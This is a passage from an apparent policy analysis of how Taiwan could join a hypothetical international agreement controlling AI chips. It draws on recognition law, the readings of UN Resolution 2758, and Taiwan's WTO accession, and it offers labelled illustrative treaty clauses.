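A government can sign an agreement with Taiwan without recognising it, although some governments worry that signing anything would amount to recognition. Hsieh explains in *Talking Points*, a 2025 lecture on Taiwan's trade agreements, that concluding a treaty can imply recognition, but only if the government unequivocally intends it to. Each government interprets its own intention, so it has not recognised Taiwan if it signs an agreement and says that its one-China policy has not changed.

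Courts have not always reasoned this way. In two cases involving Singapore Airlines in the 2000s, courts had to decide whether Taiwan had sovereign immunity, which protects states from foreign courts. Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a bilateral agreement with Taiwan showed only cooperation. A Canadian court granted immunity because it found that Taiwan met the criteria for statehood. Since that ruling was based on facts about Taiwan rather than on any agreement, a government could not have prevented it by refusing to sign one.

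In practice, governments word their agreements with Taiwan carefully and use unofficial signatories. Hsieh notes that many write "authorities" instead of "state" and "arrangement" instead of "treaty". The United States and Taiwan have made about 370 agreements since 1979 through AIT and TECRO, which are technically non-governmental. The US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes a February 2026 deal as reached "under the auspices of" the two offices and for the benefit of "both territories". Some scholars question whether such bodies can bind governments, but Hsieh knows of no government that has challenged the agreements on that ground. Beijing itself signed a trade agreement with Taiwan in 2010, through associations set up for such dealings.

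Joining the same multilateral treaty is weaker evidence of recognition than signing a bilateral one, since a government does not choose all its fellow members. A government still worried about implying recognition can attach a disclaimer. When Syria joined the Vienna Convention in 1970, it declared that joining did not signify recognition of Israel. A compute agreement could include a general disclaimer in its text, so no party would need to mention Taiwan.

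These devices deal with the legal risk, but Beijing may object anyway. Hsieh finds that Beijing has no fixed position. It tolerated Taiwan's agreements with Singapore and New Zealand under President Ma Ying-jeou, whose government sought closer ties with the mainland, but has opposed new ones under his successors. In 2022 China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop "negotiating agreements with implications of sovereignty and of official nature", the Taipei Times (2022) reported. Hsieh thinks that Taiwan's many agreements together blur the line between recognition and non-recognition. Beijing therefore has some reason to worry about the next one, even if its disclaimer is perfect.

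### Territory that a party claims but does not control

Even if the participation clause excluded Taiwan, the agreement might still apply there. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty binds each party for its entire territory unless the parties intend otherwise. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it would consider Taiwan covered by China's signature. It took a similar position in 2001, when it ratified the UN covenant on economic and social rights and declared void the signature Taiwan had made in China's name in 1967.

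Reading China's "jurisdiction" to include Taiwan would be awkward for Beijing too, because China would be in breach if TSMC hid chips that no Chinese official could inspect. Other governments need not accept this reading, since "jurisdiction" can mean either the legal right to govern a place or actually governing it, and only Taipei actually governs Taiwan.

Whose law applies determines who could lawfully admit inspectors. Inspectors with only Beijing's permission would have no right to enter under the law that Taiwan's courts and police enforce. Inspectors with only Taipei's permission would break no law in force on the island, but Beijing could call the visit a violation of its sovereignty and dispute the findings. Negotiators would have to make Taipei's consent sufficient under the agreement or persuade Beijing not to contest it.

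The same split between claim and control has arisen with other treaties. In 1967 the General Assembly created a UN Council for Namibia to administer the territory, but South Africa continued to run it. According to the United Nations handbook, the council joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea and several UN agencies on Namibia's behalf. If China signed for Taiwan, it would also be signing for a territory it does not govern. The legal comparison is weaker, because the International Court of Justice had found South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal, and it has made no such finding about the government in Taipei.

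Cyprus joined the European Union in 2004 as a whole island, although its government did not control the north. A protocol to the accession treaty suspended EU law in the areas outside the government's effective control. This let Cyprus keep its claim to the north without being responsible for applying EU law there. A compute agreement could not simply copy this arrangement, because suspending the rules in Taiwan would exempt the most important chip fabs.

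Inspectors have also had to work at sites that the party to an agreement no longer controlled. Russian forces seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022. The plant remained under Ukraine's safeguards agreement with the IAEA, but the agency's staff needed Russia's cooperation to work there. Inspections in Taiwan would be easier in one respect, because Taipei has long experience of admitting nuclear inspectors.

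Beijing already accepts that different treaties can apply in different parts of what it regards as one country. When it took over Hong Kong in 1997 and Macao in 1999, it sent the UN lists of treaties that would apply in each, including some that China itself had not joined. Denmark, by contrast, joined the treaty on the International Criminal Court but excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands. Beijing could likewise declare that its membership in a compute agreement did not extend to Taiwan. This would preserve its claim, since Beijing would be deciding how a treaty applied to what it considers its own territory, and would leave room for Taiwan to take on the duties separately. Taipei would reject the premise that Taiwan is Beijing's territory, but it might accept the arrangement.

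### Model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations of how a compute agreement could include Taiwan without calling it a state. None comes from an existing draft.

> **Participation (illustration).** The States and authorities listed in Annex I may become Parties. Annex I may list an authority that regulates the making and export of AI chips in an area. Such an authority has the same rights and duties under this Agreement as a State that joins.

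> **Area of application (illustration).** Each Party shall apply this Agreement in the area where it in practice regulates the making and export of AI chips. Inspectors shall enter a facility with the consent of the Party that regulates it. No Party is responsible for facilities that another Party regulates.

> **Disclaimer (illustration).** Nothing in this Agreement, and no act under it, implies recognition of any state or government or affects any claim to territory.

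The first clause uses a closed list, so other unrecognised governments could not join by claiming to regulate chips. It also spares Taiwan a later vote on its admission. The negotiators would still have to agree on the name to put in the annex, and Beijing might object more strongly to equal rights for Taiwan than to the name. If Beijing blocked those rights, Taiwan could have access to trade without any say in decisions.

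Like the Cyprus protocol, the second clause is based on who controls the territory, but it assigns the duties to whoever governs the area instead of suspending them. Beijing would also benefit somewhat, because it would not have to answer for TSMC's breaches, but it would probably object that the wording makes its consent to inspections irrelevant. The disclaimer is meant to let Beijing say that it has conceded nothing, and Taipei could say the same.

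The agreement would also need a depositary willing to receive Taiwan's instrument. Given the UN Secretary-General's practice, negotiators would do better to choose a government or the head of the agreement's own technical body.

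## UN Resolution 2758 and its competing readings

The UN Secretary-General rejects Taiwan's treaty instruments on the basis of General Assembly Resolution 2758, which is about 150 words long and does not contain the word "Taiwan". Governments agree that the resolution gave China's seat to the People's Republic in 1971, but disagree about whether it also decided anything about Taiwan.

### The vote of 25 October 1971

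After it moved to Taipei in 1949, the government of the Republic of China kept China's seat at the UN, including the permanent seat on the Security Council. Both it and its rival in Beijing claimed to be the government of all China. Through the 1960s the United States kept Beijing out by persuading the General Assembly to declare China's representation an "important question", which under the UN Charter needs a two-thirds majority. Support for Beijing still grew, and in 1970, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the votes in its favour outnumbered those against for the first time.

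In July 1971, 17 states, including Algeria, Albania and Yugoslavia, asked the UN General Assembly to restore Beijing's "lawful rights". *Political and security questions*, a chapter in the UN's yearbook for that year, summarises their memorandum, in which they dismissed the Republic of China as a myth "fabricated out of a portion of Chinese territory".

Washington proposed *dual representation*, under which Beijing would get a seat and Taipei would keep one. The US State Department's official history concludes that the plan no longer had a chance once Henry Kissinger returned from a secret trip to China and the world learned that President Richard Nixon would visit Beijing. Taipei gave the plan little support. China Books Review's *The inevitable vote* argues that if Taipei had backed it, Beijing would have had to refuse a seat it had long sought, because Taiwan would still have been in the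 UN.

The outcome on 25 October depended on a series of procedural votes. The United Nations and *Cablegram to Canberra* (Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, 1971), an Australian diplomat's report, both record these votes.

| Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put off voting until the next day | 53 | 56 | 19 | Defeated |
| Vote first on the US-backed "important question" draft | 61 | 53 | 15 | Carried |
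| Require two-thirds to remove the Republic of China | 55 | 59 | 15 | Defeated |
| Vote separately on expelling Chiang's representatives | 51 | 61 | 16 | Defeated |
| Adopt Resolution 2758 | 76 | 35 | 17 | Carried |

Taipei's delegation walked out just before the final vote. The resolution passed by 76 votes to 35, or 68 per cent of the votes cast for or against, so a two-thirds rule might not have saved Taipei's seat. But some delegations may have joined the winning side once the outcome was clear.

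In the resolution's one operative paragraph, the Assembly decided to restore "all its rights" to the People's Republic and to recognise its representatives as "the only legitimate representatives of China to the United Nations". It also decided to "expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", the president in Taipei, from the UN and "all the organizations related to it". The paragraph does not address China's borders, who owns Taiwan or who represents the people living there.

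### Beijing's reading

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published Beijing's fullest argument in September 2025, in *China's Position Paper on the United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758*. The ministry maintains that the resolution settled "once and for all" who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan.

Beijing's argument starts from the continuity of the Chinese state. China was a founding member of the UN in 1945, under the name Republic of China. Beijing holds that the change of government in 1949 did not alter the state or its territory, which included Taiwan because Japan had returned the island to China in 1945. Since the UN admits only states and China has one seat, Beijing concludes that the government holding that seat also represents Taiwan.

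The ministry also answers the objection that the resolution does not name Taiwan. In its view, the drafters could not have written "the government of the Republic of China" because the government that fled to Taipei was no longer the one that had signed the Charter in 1945. It says they also could not have written "the Taiwan authorities", because the people they were expelling had claimed to represent China, so they named Chiang Kai-shek instead.

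Taipei's position in 1971 supports this account. Xin (2025), in a commentary that defends Beijing's view, quotes Chiang's delegate as telling the Assembly that "Taiwan is indeed Chinese territory". Both claimants to China's seat said that the seat covered Taiwan, and no delegation represented a separate Taiwanese state. Beijing can therefore argue that if Taiwan belonged to the state whose seat was changing hands, the resolution did not need a clause about Taiwan.

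Beijing reads the resolution broadly. In the *Letter dated 29 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2025), its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, wrote that Taiwan has no right to take part in the UN or in other "organizations and treaty bodies that only accept sovereign states", and no right to take part in their activities without Beijing's consent. A compute agreement open only to states would fit that description wherever it was headquartered.

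### Washington's reading and Taipei's

The United States reads the resolution as a decision about who represents China. According to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department spokesperson said in March 2025 that every country remains free under the resolution to "engage substantively with Taiwan", and that the text is no bar to Taiwan taking part in the UN system. Washington can hold this view without deciding whether Taiwan is a state or part of China.

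The best argument for Washington's reading is that the Assembly can decide which delegation represents a member but has no general power to award territory, so it would have exceeded its powers if it had tried to settle Taiwan's status. An essay from the U.S.-Asia Law Institute points out that even the International Court of Justice decides who owns territory only when the parties have accepted its jurisdiction. According to United Nations records, a supporter of Beijing relied on the same limit in the 1970 debate when he said the Assembly had no right "to reshape the geographic map of any of its Members". He meant that it could not take Taiwan away from China, but by the same logic it could not give Taiwan to the People's Republic either.

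This objection works against the claim that the resolution made Taiwan part of the People's Republic. Beijing's position paper avoids that claim by calling the one-China principle the "premise and foundation" of the resolution. On this account, the Assembly confirmed a title that China already had. But Beijing's claim then depends on the wartime declarations and Japan's surrender, and the resolution is at most evidence of what governments believed in 1971.

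Taipei agrees with Washington that the Assembly decided only who represents China, and adds a claim about who represents Taiwan. *Taiwan's rebuttal to UNGA Resolution 2758* (Republic of China (Taiwan), 2022) argues that only the government Taiwan's people elect has the right to represent them abroad, including in the UN system. Taiwan's foreign ministry developed this argument in a September 2026 statement, reported by the Taiwanese newspaper site UDN in *外交部：2758號決議未提及台灣 聯合國勿配合中國*. It said that voters in Taiwan have chosen all of the central government's leaders and legislators since the first direct presidential election in 1996, and that the People's Republic has never governed them. The ministry also argues that the 1951 San Francisco peace treaty superseded the wartime declarations and did not hand Taiwan to the People's Republic.

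The democratic argument is persuasive about who should speak for Taiwan today, but it is weaker as a reading of a 1971 text, because Taiwan was then under martial law and its delegates claimed to represent all of China. Even if Taipei is right that the resolution gave Beijing no authority over Taiwan's people, that would not give Taiwan a right to a seat. A new member needs a recommendation from the Security Council, where Beijing has a veto.

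### "Taiwan, Province of China"

The Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, writes "Taiwan, Province of China" in official documents. The International Organization for Standardization takes the name from the UN for its list of country codes, and the name spreads from that list into commercial databases and web forms.

The UN's name for Taiwan is based on opinions from its Office of Legal Affairs, which advises the Secretariat. In one, published in the UN's legal yearbook for 2010, the office wrote that the UN regards Taiwan as a province of China "with no separate status", and that the authorities in Taipei do not have "any form of government status". Beijing now relies heavily on these words. According to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute, it seems to have first cited them in a 2022 white paper. The opinions guide UN staff but do not bind member states.

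The practice caused a dispute in 2007, when President Chen Shui-bian applied for UN membership under the name "Taiwan". JURIST's *UN rejects Taiwan bid for membership* (2007) reports that the UN legal office rejected the application, citing a one-China policy. China's foreign ministry called the attempt a "separatist act" and said that only sovereign states may apply. Under the Charter, the Security Council and the General Assembly decide on new members, but the Secretariat's lawyers stopped the application before either could consider it.

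Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that under Resolution 2758 the UN considered Taiwan part of China. The United States objected privately that many members, itself included, had never accepted this position. According to a leaked American cable from August 2007, Ban conceded that he had gone too far and said the UN would stop describing Taiwan as part of China.

Drun and Glaser (2022), in *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan's Access*, trace how the UN legal office's guidance moved from an undefined "One China" policy towards Beijing's wording. They also report that Beijing withheld UN accreditation from non-governmental groups whose websites did not describe Taiwan as part of China, and that it had Taiwan's name changed in historic UN documents. Wu and Lin (2024), in *Taiwan and the Myth of UN General Assembly Resolution 2758*, recount that a UN spokesperson again referred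 to "our standing on Taiwan as a province of China" in May 2024. Secretary-General António Guterres was more cautious in his *Remarks on the 50th anniversary of General Assembly resolution 2758*, where he quoted the resolution's words about China's representation and praised China's work at the UN.

### How the readings hold up

On wording alone, the resolution supports Washington's reading. Every operative phrase concerns representatives and the places they occupy. Seating a government does not usually settle its borders. For example, China and India dispute large areas of the Himalayas, and nobody thinks the Assembly settled that dispute by seating Beijing in 1971. In 1950, the Assembly had also adopted a general rule, Resolution 396, for cases in which two governments claim one seat. Under that rule, the Assembly's choice does not by itself affect individual members' direct relations with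 the state concerned.

The defeated drafts give Beijing's reading more support. By refusing a separate vote on the expulsion clause, the Assembly rejected the simplest way to seat Beijing while keeping Taipei. That vote makes it hard to argue that the Assembly left room for a second Chinese delegation.

The same drafts are poor evidence about sovereignty over Taiwan. The General Assembly never voted on dual representation, because adopting the resolution had already settled the matter. Saudi Arabia proposed that Taiwan keep a seat until its people could decide their future in a UN-supervised referendum, but the Assembly could reject such a referendum without deciding that Taiwan belongs to Beijing. Wu and Lin write in the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) that proposals on the title to Taiwan failed for lack of support, and that the majority agreed on China's representation "but nothing more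 than that".

The states that voted for Beijing did not all hold the same view of Taiwan. UN records of an October 1971 debate show one supporter calling the island a Chinese province. Chile's delegate, Zegers, said in one of the debates on China's seat that his country's vote for Beijing implied no position on territories Beijing did not control. The roll call in *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 2758* (1971) shows Britain and Canada in favour, although Britain then regarded Taiwan's legal status as undetermined and Canada had only "taken note" of Beijing's claim a year earlier. Drun and Glaser's appendix of statements by states that voted yes shows a similar range of opinion. These records do not support the claim in Beijing's position paper that an "overwhelming majority" recognised Taiwan as part of China during the consultations.

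The UN system has mostly excluded Taiwan for half a century, and most members have gone along with it. But Taipei kept China's seats at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, both UN specialised agencies, until 1980, nine years after the Assembly voted to expel it from all related organisations. Beijing later agreed to let Taiwan attend some UN health and aviation meetings. In his 2025 letter, Fu wrote that Beijing had made these "proper arrangements" under the one-China principle and ended them because Taiwan's present ruling party rejects the 1992 Consensus, an understanding that there is one China. If Beijing can admit Taiwan to a UN meeting when it chooses, the resolution cannot be an absolute bar, though in practice it gives Beijing a strong claim to be asked first.

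Washington's reading is therefore the best account of what the Assembly decided. But UN officials act more in line with Beijing's reading, and negotiators would still have to deal with those officials even if they won the legal argument.

### Motions and replies since 2024

Since 2024, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Australia, Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have passed motions against Beijing's reading, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a network of legislators, has encouraged the campaign. Taiwan's September 2026 statement also lists Japan and Sweden among the countries whose government or legislature has rejected that reading, and notes that the EU had recently pointed out that the word "Taiwan" does not appear in the resolution.

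Governments have challenged Beijing's reading at the UN as well. Fu said he wrote his letter of 29 September 2025 because "a small number of countries" had distorted the resolution in their speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate. China's foreign ministry published its position paper the next day. Focus Taiwan, the English service of Taiwan's national news agency, reported that Taipei replied within a day or so that only its elected government could represent Taiwan's people at the UN. In October 2025 China's ambassador to Canada wrote in *UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 Brooks No Distortion or Challenge* (Wang, 2025) that "certain forces" were reviving the falsehood that Taiwan's status is undetermined.

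In September 2026, President Lai Ching-te said that the resolution had nothing to do with Taiwan. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied on 8 September that this "distortion" exposed his separatism, according to Global Times' *Lai authorities' distortion of UNGA Resolution 2758 exposes separatist nature* (2026). She cited the wartime declarations, on which Beijing's title to Taiwan would depend however the resolution is read.

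On 7 October the European Parliament adopted a recommendation on relations with China that rejected Beijing's efforts to restrict Taiwan's international participation, according to Focus Taiwan's *EU lawmakers vote to reject Chinese pressure on Taiwan's global role* (2026). Its members noted that the EU has a one-China policy and has never endorsed the one-China principle, UA.News' *European Parliament rejects China's pressure on Taiwan's international participation* reports. They asked the UN to admit Taiwanese passport holders to its tours and events. They also called for closer cooperation with Taiwan on semiconductors and suggested a memorandum on critical supply chains.

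None of these motions binds the UN, and most do not bind the governments concerned. They come mainly from wealthy democracies, and a similar motion in the General Assembly would probably fail. They help Taiwan because Beijing can no longer plausibly describe its reading as a consensus. They also give a government that wanted Taiwan in a compute agreement some domestic backing against Beijing's legal objection.

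### What this means for a compute agreement

A compute agreement inside the UN system would face this dispute as soon as it set up its chip registry, which would have to give a place of manufacture for each entry. Under Secretariat practice, the registry would label most of the world's AI chips "Taiwan, Province of China". Taipei would object to supplying data under that name, and Beijing would object if the registry used "Taiwan" alone.

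Inspections would raise a harder problem, because UN staff who followed the legal office's advice could not treat Taipei as a government, yet only Taipei could let them into TSMC's fabs. Taiwanese officials and engineers might also be unable to use their own passports to enter UN premises for technical meetings. The IAEA, which is part of the wider UN system, inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan, so these obstacles can be overcome. But a new body would need an exception from the start, and Beijing could refuse it.

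Negotiators could avoid most of this by founding the agreement outside the UN. The expulsion clause covers only the UN and organisations related to it, so an independent body could choose its own name for Taiwan and deal directly with Taipei. But if that body later hired a UN agency to carry out inspections, or signed a cooperation agreement with the UN as the chemical weapons inspectorate has done, Beijing could argue that it had become a related organisation. That argument would not be conclusive, since Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization, which the UN lists as a related organisation.

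Beijing has persuaded some governments to cite Resolution 2758 when expelling Taiwan from bodies unconnected to the UN, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2023 the six-country Central American Parliament voted to remove Taiwan as a permanent observer, a position it had held since 1999, and invited China to take its place. A compute agreement would be more exposed to this pressure than the parliament was, because it would need China as a member from the outset, and Beijing could make acceptance of its reading of the resolution a condition of signing.

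## Joining the World Trade Organization as a customs territory

Beijing accepted Taiwan as a fellow member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) while negotiating its own entry. The WTO sets the rules for trade between its members, which do not have to be states. Taiwan could therefore join as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu" on 1 January 2002, after China joined on 11 December 2001. Charnovitz (2006), in *Taiwan's WTO Membership and Its International Implications*, called the WTO the only major international organisation in which Taiwan could be a full member.

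### The rule

The WTO grew out of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty. Many colonies set their own tariffs at the time, so the drafters made room for territories as well as countries. When Taiwan applied, SUNS (1990), a Geneva bulletin on trade diplomacy, printed the relevant provision, Article XXXIII. It allowed a government to join GATT on behalf of a "separate customs territory" with full autonomy over its foreign trade. The existing members had to agree terms with the applicant and approve them by a two-thirds majority.

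Article XII of the Marrakesh Agreement, which founded the WTO in 1995, lets a customs territory join in its own right. Under Article XXXIII of the earlier General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government had to join on the territory's behalf. Both articles require the applicant to show that it runs its own trade policy and to win the approval of two-thirds of the members, who need not decide who has sovereignty over the territory.

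Hong Kong and Macau entered GATT by a different route. If a territory had full autonomy in trade, the country responsible for it could sponsor its entry with a formal declaration. Britain did this for Hong Kong in 1986, and Portugal did it for Macau in 1991. Beijing, which was due to take over both territories, sent GATT its own declarations. When Hong Kong joined, a GATT spokesman told SUNS (1986) that a territory needed full control over its trade policy but not sovereign independence.

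Taiwan applied for itself under Article XXXIII because only Beijing could have claimed to be its sponsor, and Taipei would not have accepted that. Some GATT officials and diplomats told SUNS (1992) that Taiwan could enter as a customs territory only if the People's Republic was already a member. Article XXXIII contains no such condition, but Beijing could more easily present Taiwan as one of its own customs territories, like Hong Kong, if the People's Republic joined first.

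### From application to membership

The Republic of China was an original party to GATT but withdrew in 1950, after losing the mainland. It returned as an observer in 1965 and lost that status in 1971, following Resolution 2758. In January 1990 Taipei applied for membership under the customs-territory name, which lists the islands Taipei governs and does not describe them as China or a state. The GATT Council, which ran the organisation between annual sessions, did not take up the application for more than two and a half years.

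Beijing's application was stuck too. Beijing wanted to "resume" China's original place in GATT, and a working party had been discussing terms since 1988. Those talks almost stopped after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989. SUNS (1992) described the eventual bargain, in which Beijing let the Council consider Taiwan's application and the members agreed to move forward with China's.

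In private consultations, the GATT Council's chairman, B. K. Zutshi of India, settled the terms for considering Taiwan's application, which he read out on 29 September 1992. A new working party would examine the application, while the one on China would continue without delay. The Council would adopt China's terms of entry before Taiwan's. Taiwan's representation would follow the model of Hong Kong and Macau, and its delegates' titles would have no implications for sovereignty. According to SUNS's *GATT COUNCIL ESTABLISHES WORKING PARTY ON ACCESSION OF "CHINESE TAIPEH"* (1992), the Swiss authorities were to treat Taiwan's office in Geneva on the same basis.

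Reports of Zutshi's opening words differ slightly. According to the SUNS report, everyone acknowledged that there was only one China. According to the WTO account reproduced in Kong's *Cross-Taiwan Strait Relations* (2004), the members acknowledged "the view" that there was only one. The second wording commits the members to less, much like the US formula of 1979. Both versions attribute the one-China idea to Resolution 2758.

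Taiwan attended the Council as an observer from November 1992, and the working party began to examine its trade laws while individual members negotiated with Taipei over access to its market. *The 2001 WTO accession of the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan* counts 11 formal meetings of the working party and about 200 bilateral meetings with 30 members. Taiwan cut many tariffs in advance, which the Congressional Research Service called a "down payment" on membership. The working party's final report lists 63 paragraphs of specific commitments, all of which became part of Taiwan's terms of entry.

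Taiwan's terms were complete about 18 months before the WTO's members cleared them, but under the 1992 understanding it had to wait for China, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan follows China on WTO membership* (2001). Kong recounts that in July 2000, during this wait, Beijing tried to change the formula by asking the members to describe Taiwan as a "Separate Customs Territory of China". The United States refused, and Beijing eventually dropped the demand.

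WTO members cleared China's terms on 17 September 2001 and Taiwan's the next day. At a conference in Doha that November, trade ministers formally approved both in the same order, again a day apart. The WTO's *Notification of Acceptance* (2001) records that the "Government of the Separate Customs Territory" accepted its terms on 12 November, subject to ratification. Taiwan's legislature had already passed 14 laws to meet WTO rules, and it ratified the agreement that week.

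### What Taiwan gained

Taiwan has the same vote as any other member. The WTO nearly always decides by consensus, so in practice Taiwan can block a decision. In November 2007, Taiwan announced that it would oppose the appointment of a Chinese lawyer, Zhang Yuejiao, to the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, because it doubted her impartiality. An editorial in the Taipei Times defended the move on the grounds that Taiwan had few other places to protect its trade. Other governments were annoyed, and Taiwan dropped its opposition, so Zhang took her seat.

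Membership also binds Taiwan to trade rules and lets it enforce them against other members. With limited exceptions, Taiwan must treat all members' goods equally, and they must do the same for Taiwan's goods. If a member breaks the rules, Taiwan can take it before a panel. It won a case over European tariffs on electronics in 2010, alongside the United States and Japan, and another over Indian tariffs on phones and similar goods in 2023. Enforcement has been weaker since 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the judges it needed to hear appeals. A government that loses before a panel can now avoid a final ruling by filing an appeal, because the Appellate Body can't hear it.

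Taiwan could also bring a WTO case against China. Charnovitz argues that their membership creates some rule of law across the Taiwan Strait, although it is not a bilateral treaty and does not alter their legal relationship. Article XIII of the Marrakesh Agreement lets a member declare, when it or another government joins, that WTO rules will not apply between the two of them. Beijing and Taipei could each have used it against the other, but neither did.

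WTO membership might help Taiwan if a compute agreement left it out. The rules generally forbid members from banning exports to one another, so Taiwan could file a complaint if the Netherlands refused to let ASML sell machines to TSMC because Taiwan was not a party to the agreement. The European Union, which handles such cases for its members, would probably invoke the exception for essential security interests. Taiwan might well lose, but the EU would have to defend the exclusion before a panel.

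Taiwan's WTO membership meets several needs that a compute agreement would have, including binding promises, lawful trade and a voice in decisions, but it offers little precedent for inspection. The WTO monitors members by reviewing their policies and asking for explanations, as its secretariat did for the *Trade Policy Review* (2023) of Taiwan. It does not send staff into factories to count products.

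Charnovitz also sees a danger in Taiwan's exclusion from the bodies that write international standards. WTO rules on food safety, for example, refer to standards from a UN commission that Taiwan does not belong to. A compute agreement could create the same problem if it let Taiwan vote on the agreement's rules but took technical standards, such as the format of a chip's identifier, from a UN agency.

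### Friction since 2002

The Hong Kong and Macau model soon led to a dispute over titles. Taiwan called its office in Geneva a "Permanent Mission", as states do, while Hong Kong and Macau had representative offices. In February 2003, according to Kong, the WTO's director-general, Supachai Panitchpakdi, asked Taiwan to rename the mission an "office" and to stop using diplomatic titles and ranks. He also wanted it to avoid wording in WTO documents that implied sovereignty, including references to its central government. Supachai based his request on the 1992 statement, while Taipei blamed pressure from Beijing. The statement covered Taiwan's time as a GATT observer and then member, but the WTO replaced GATT before Taiwan could join GATT, so it was arguable whether the terms still applied.

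A 2021 commentary in the Taipei Times complained that the customs-territory name had forced Taiwan to adopt Hong Kong-style office titles. But in March 2026 Taiwan's delegation was still using some diplomatic titles, referring to its "Permanent Representative" and "our ambassador".

Names also delayed Taiwan's entry to the Government Procurement Agreement, an optional WTO treaty that opens public contracts to foreign bidders. Taiwan committed to seeking membership when it joined the WTO, but it did not become a party until July 2009. Each party must list the public bodies whose contracts it will open, and by most accounts Beijing objected to the titles of Taiwan's ministries and agencies because they implied a national government. The parties approved Taiwan's entry in December 2008 on the understanding that the names had no implications for sovereignty.

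A compute agreement would need a similar list, naming the authorities that license fabs and receive inspectors. TSMC's main fabs are in science parks overseen by Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council, so listing the council could start the same argument over the word "National" in its name.

Beijing has been reluctant to deal with Taiwan through the WTO because it considers trade across the strait an internal matter. In November 2002 it asked to discuss steel imports but addressed Taiwan's mission as an economic and trade office. Taipei refused to meet until Beijing used the correct title. Beijing gave in, and the two sides held talks in Geneva that winter. Kong, a law professor in China, thinks Beijing had concluded that such talks could not make Taiwan a state, because Taiwan had not joined the WTO as one.

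That episode remained an exception. Taiwan still bans more than 2,000 kinds of goods from the mainland, which is hard to reconcile with equal treatment. Beijing acted against the bans in 2023 without bringing a WTO case. Its commerce ministry investigated them under Chinese law, found that they broke WTO rules, and withdrew some tariff cuts it had given Taiwan under their 2010 trade agreement. Taiwan has complained at WTO meetings about Chinese bans on its fruit and fish but did not bring a formal case either, so its right to sue Beijing has so far mattered more for its status than as a way to settle disputes.

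Taiwan's most recent dispute was over entry to the WTO's ministerial conference, which Cameroon hosted in March 2026. On 21 February, Cameroon issued registration papers that gave the Taiwanese delegates' nationality as "Taiwan, Province of China". The *Statement on Visa Exemption Granted by the Host Member of the MC14* (2026), from Taiwan's WTO delegation, gives Taipei's account. The delegation had been asking Cameroon for a meeting on logistics since November 2024 but did not get one until 5 March. It set a deadline of 16 March for a solution, and on 20 March it announced that it would not attend. A visa exemption arrived that evening. It misspelled several names and listed all ten men in the delegation, with the possible exception of the permanent representative, as women. Taipei judged the exemption too late and too unreliable to use.

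Cameroon could not take away Taiwan's WTO membership, but it could decide who entered the country. A compute agreement would need to require any government hosting a meeting to admit every member's delegates under the names used in the treaty. The same requirement should cover inspectors, because otherwise Taiwan could have the right to join an inspection team but be unable to reach the site.

### A chip version of the test

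Negotiators could adapt the WTO's rule to chips. No existing draft contains such a clause, but it might read:

> **Accession (illustration).** Any State, or any separate territory whose authorities have full autonomy in regulating the production and export of AI chips, may join this Agreement on terms agreed with its members.

To meet this test, an applicant would have to show that its own law lets it license a fab, send in inspectors and stop production, and that its own customs officers decide whether chips can leave. Taiwan would pass because the government in Taipei already does each of these things or could pass a law to do it, and nobody else can do them on the island.

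The word "full" in "full autonomy" could cause difficulty. The United States restricts what TSMC may sell to Chinese customers because TSMC's fabs use American technology, and TSMC cannot buy a new lithography machine without Dutch approval. If autonomy meant freedom from other governments' export controls, South Korea would probably also fail the test. The sensible reading is the one GATT's members used for trade, under which a territory qualified if it had legal authority over its own policy, however much it depended on foreign markets.

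The WTO process also suggests how to check the claim. Members tested Taiwan's autonomy largely by negotiating with it. Taipei agreed to cut tariffs, its legislature changed the law, and its customs service applied the new rates. A working party on chips could ask Taiwan, before it joins, to pass a law admitting inspectors to TSMC's fabs. Passing that law would be more convincing evidence of who is in charge there than any argument about statehood.

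Article XIII of the WTO agreement would not transfer well to a compute agreement. Under an equivalent provision, Beijing could let Taiwan in and then refuse to apply the rules to it. That is workable in the WTO because two members can trade on their own terms while the rest carry on as usual. But a chip registry would be incomplete if China, one of the two main powers, did not accept entries from Taiwan, the largest producer.

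Taiwan's separate participation was also easier for Beijing to accept in trade than it would be in chip control. By 1992 Beijing had agreed that Hong Kong and Macau could run their own trade policies under Chinese sovereignty, so it could describe Taiwan's status as a similar arrangement. Hong Kong's Basic Law, which Beijing wrote, lets the city deal with foreign governments on trade, finance and shipping but reserves defence and foreign affairs for Beijing. A registry of chip exports might count as a trade matter, but limits on the computing power behind military AI would not, and Beijing has no precedent for letting a territory it claims negotiate such limits.

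### Whether Beijing would make the same bargain again

Beijing accepted the formula mainly because its own application to join GATT had stalled, and many of the governments whose approval it needed also wanted Taiwan to join. As a non-member, Beijing had no vote on Taiwan's application. Kong adds that the WTO's narrow focus on trade made the concession easier, and the order of entry and the Hong Kong model gave Beijing a way to explain it at home.

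Taiwan joined under President Chen Shui-bian on the formula its previous government had accepted. Chen, whose party favours independence, became president in 2000, and Beijing distrusted him. But the 1992 terms were already on record, the United States would not reopen them, and Beijing was itself close to joining.

A compute agreement would reverse the two sides' positions. China would be a founder whose consent everyone needed, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would give it a veto over later decisions. It could refuse Taiwan without losing anything it already had.

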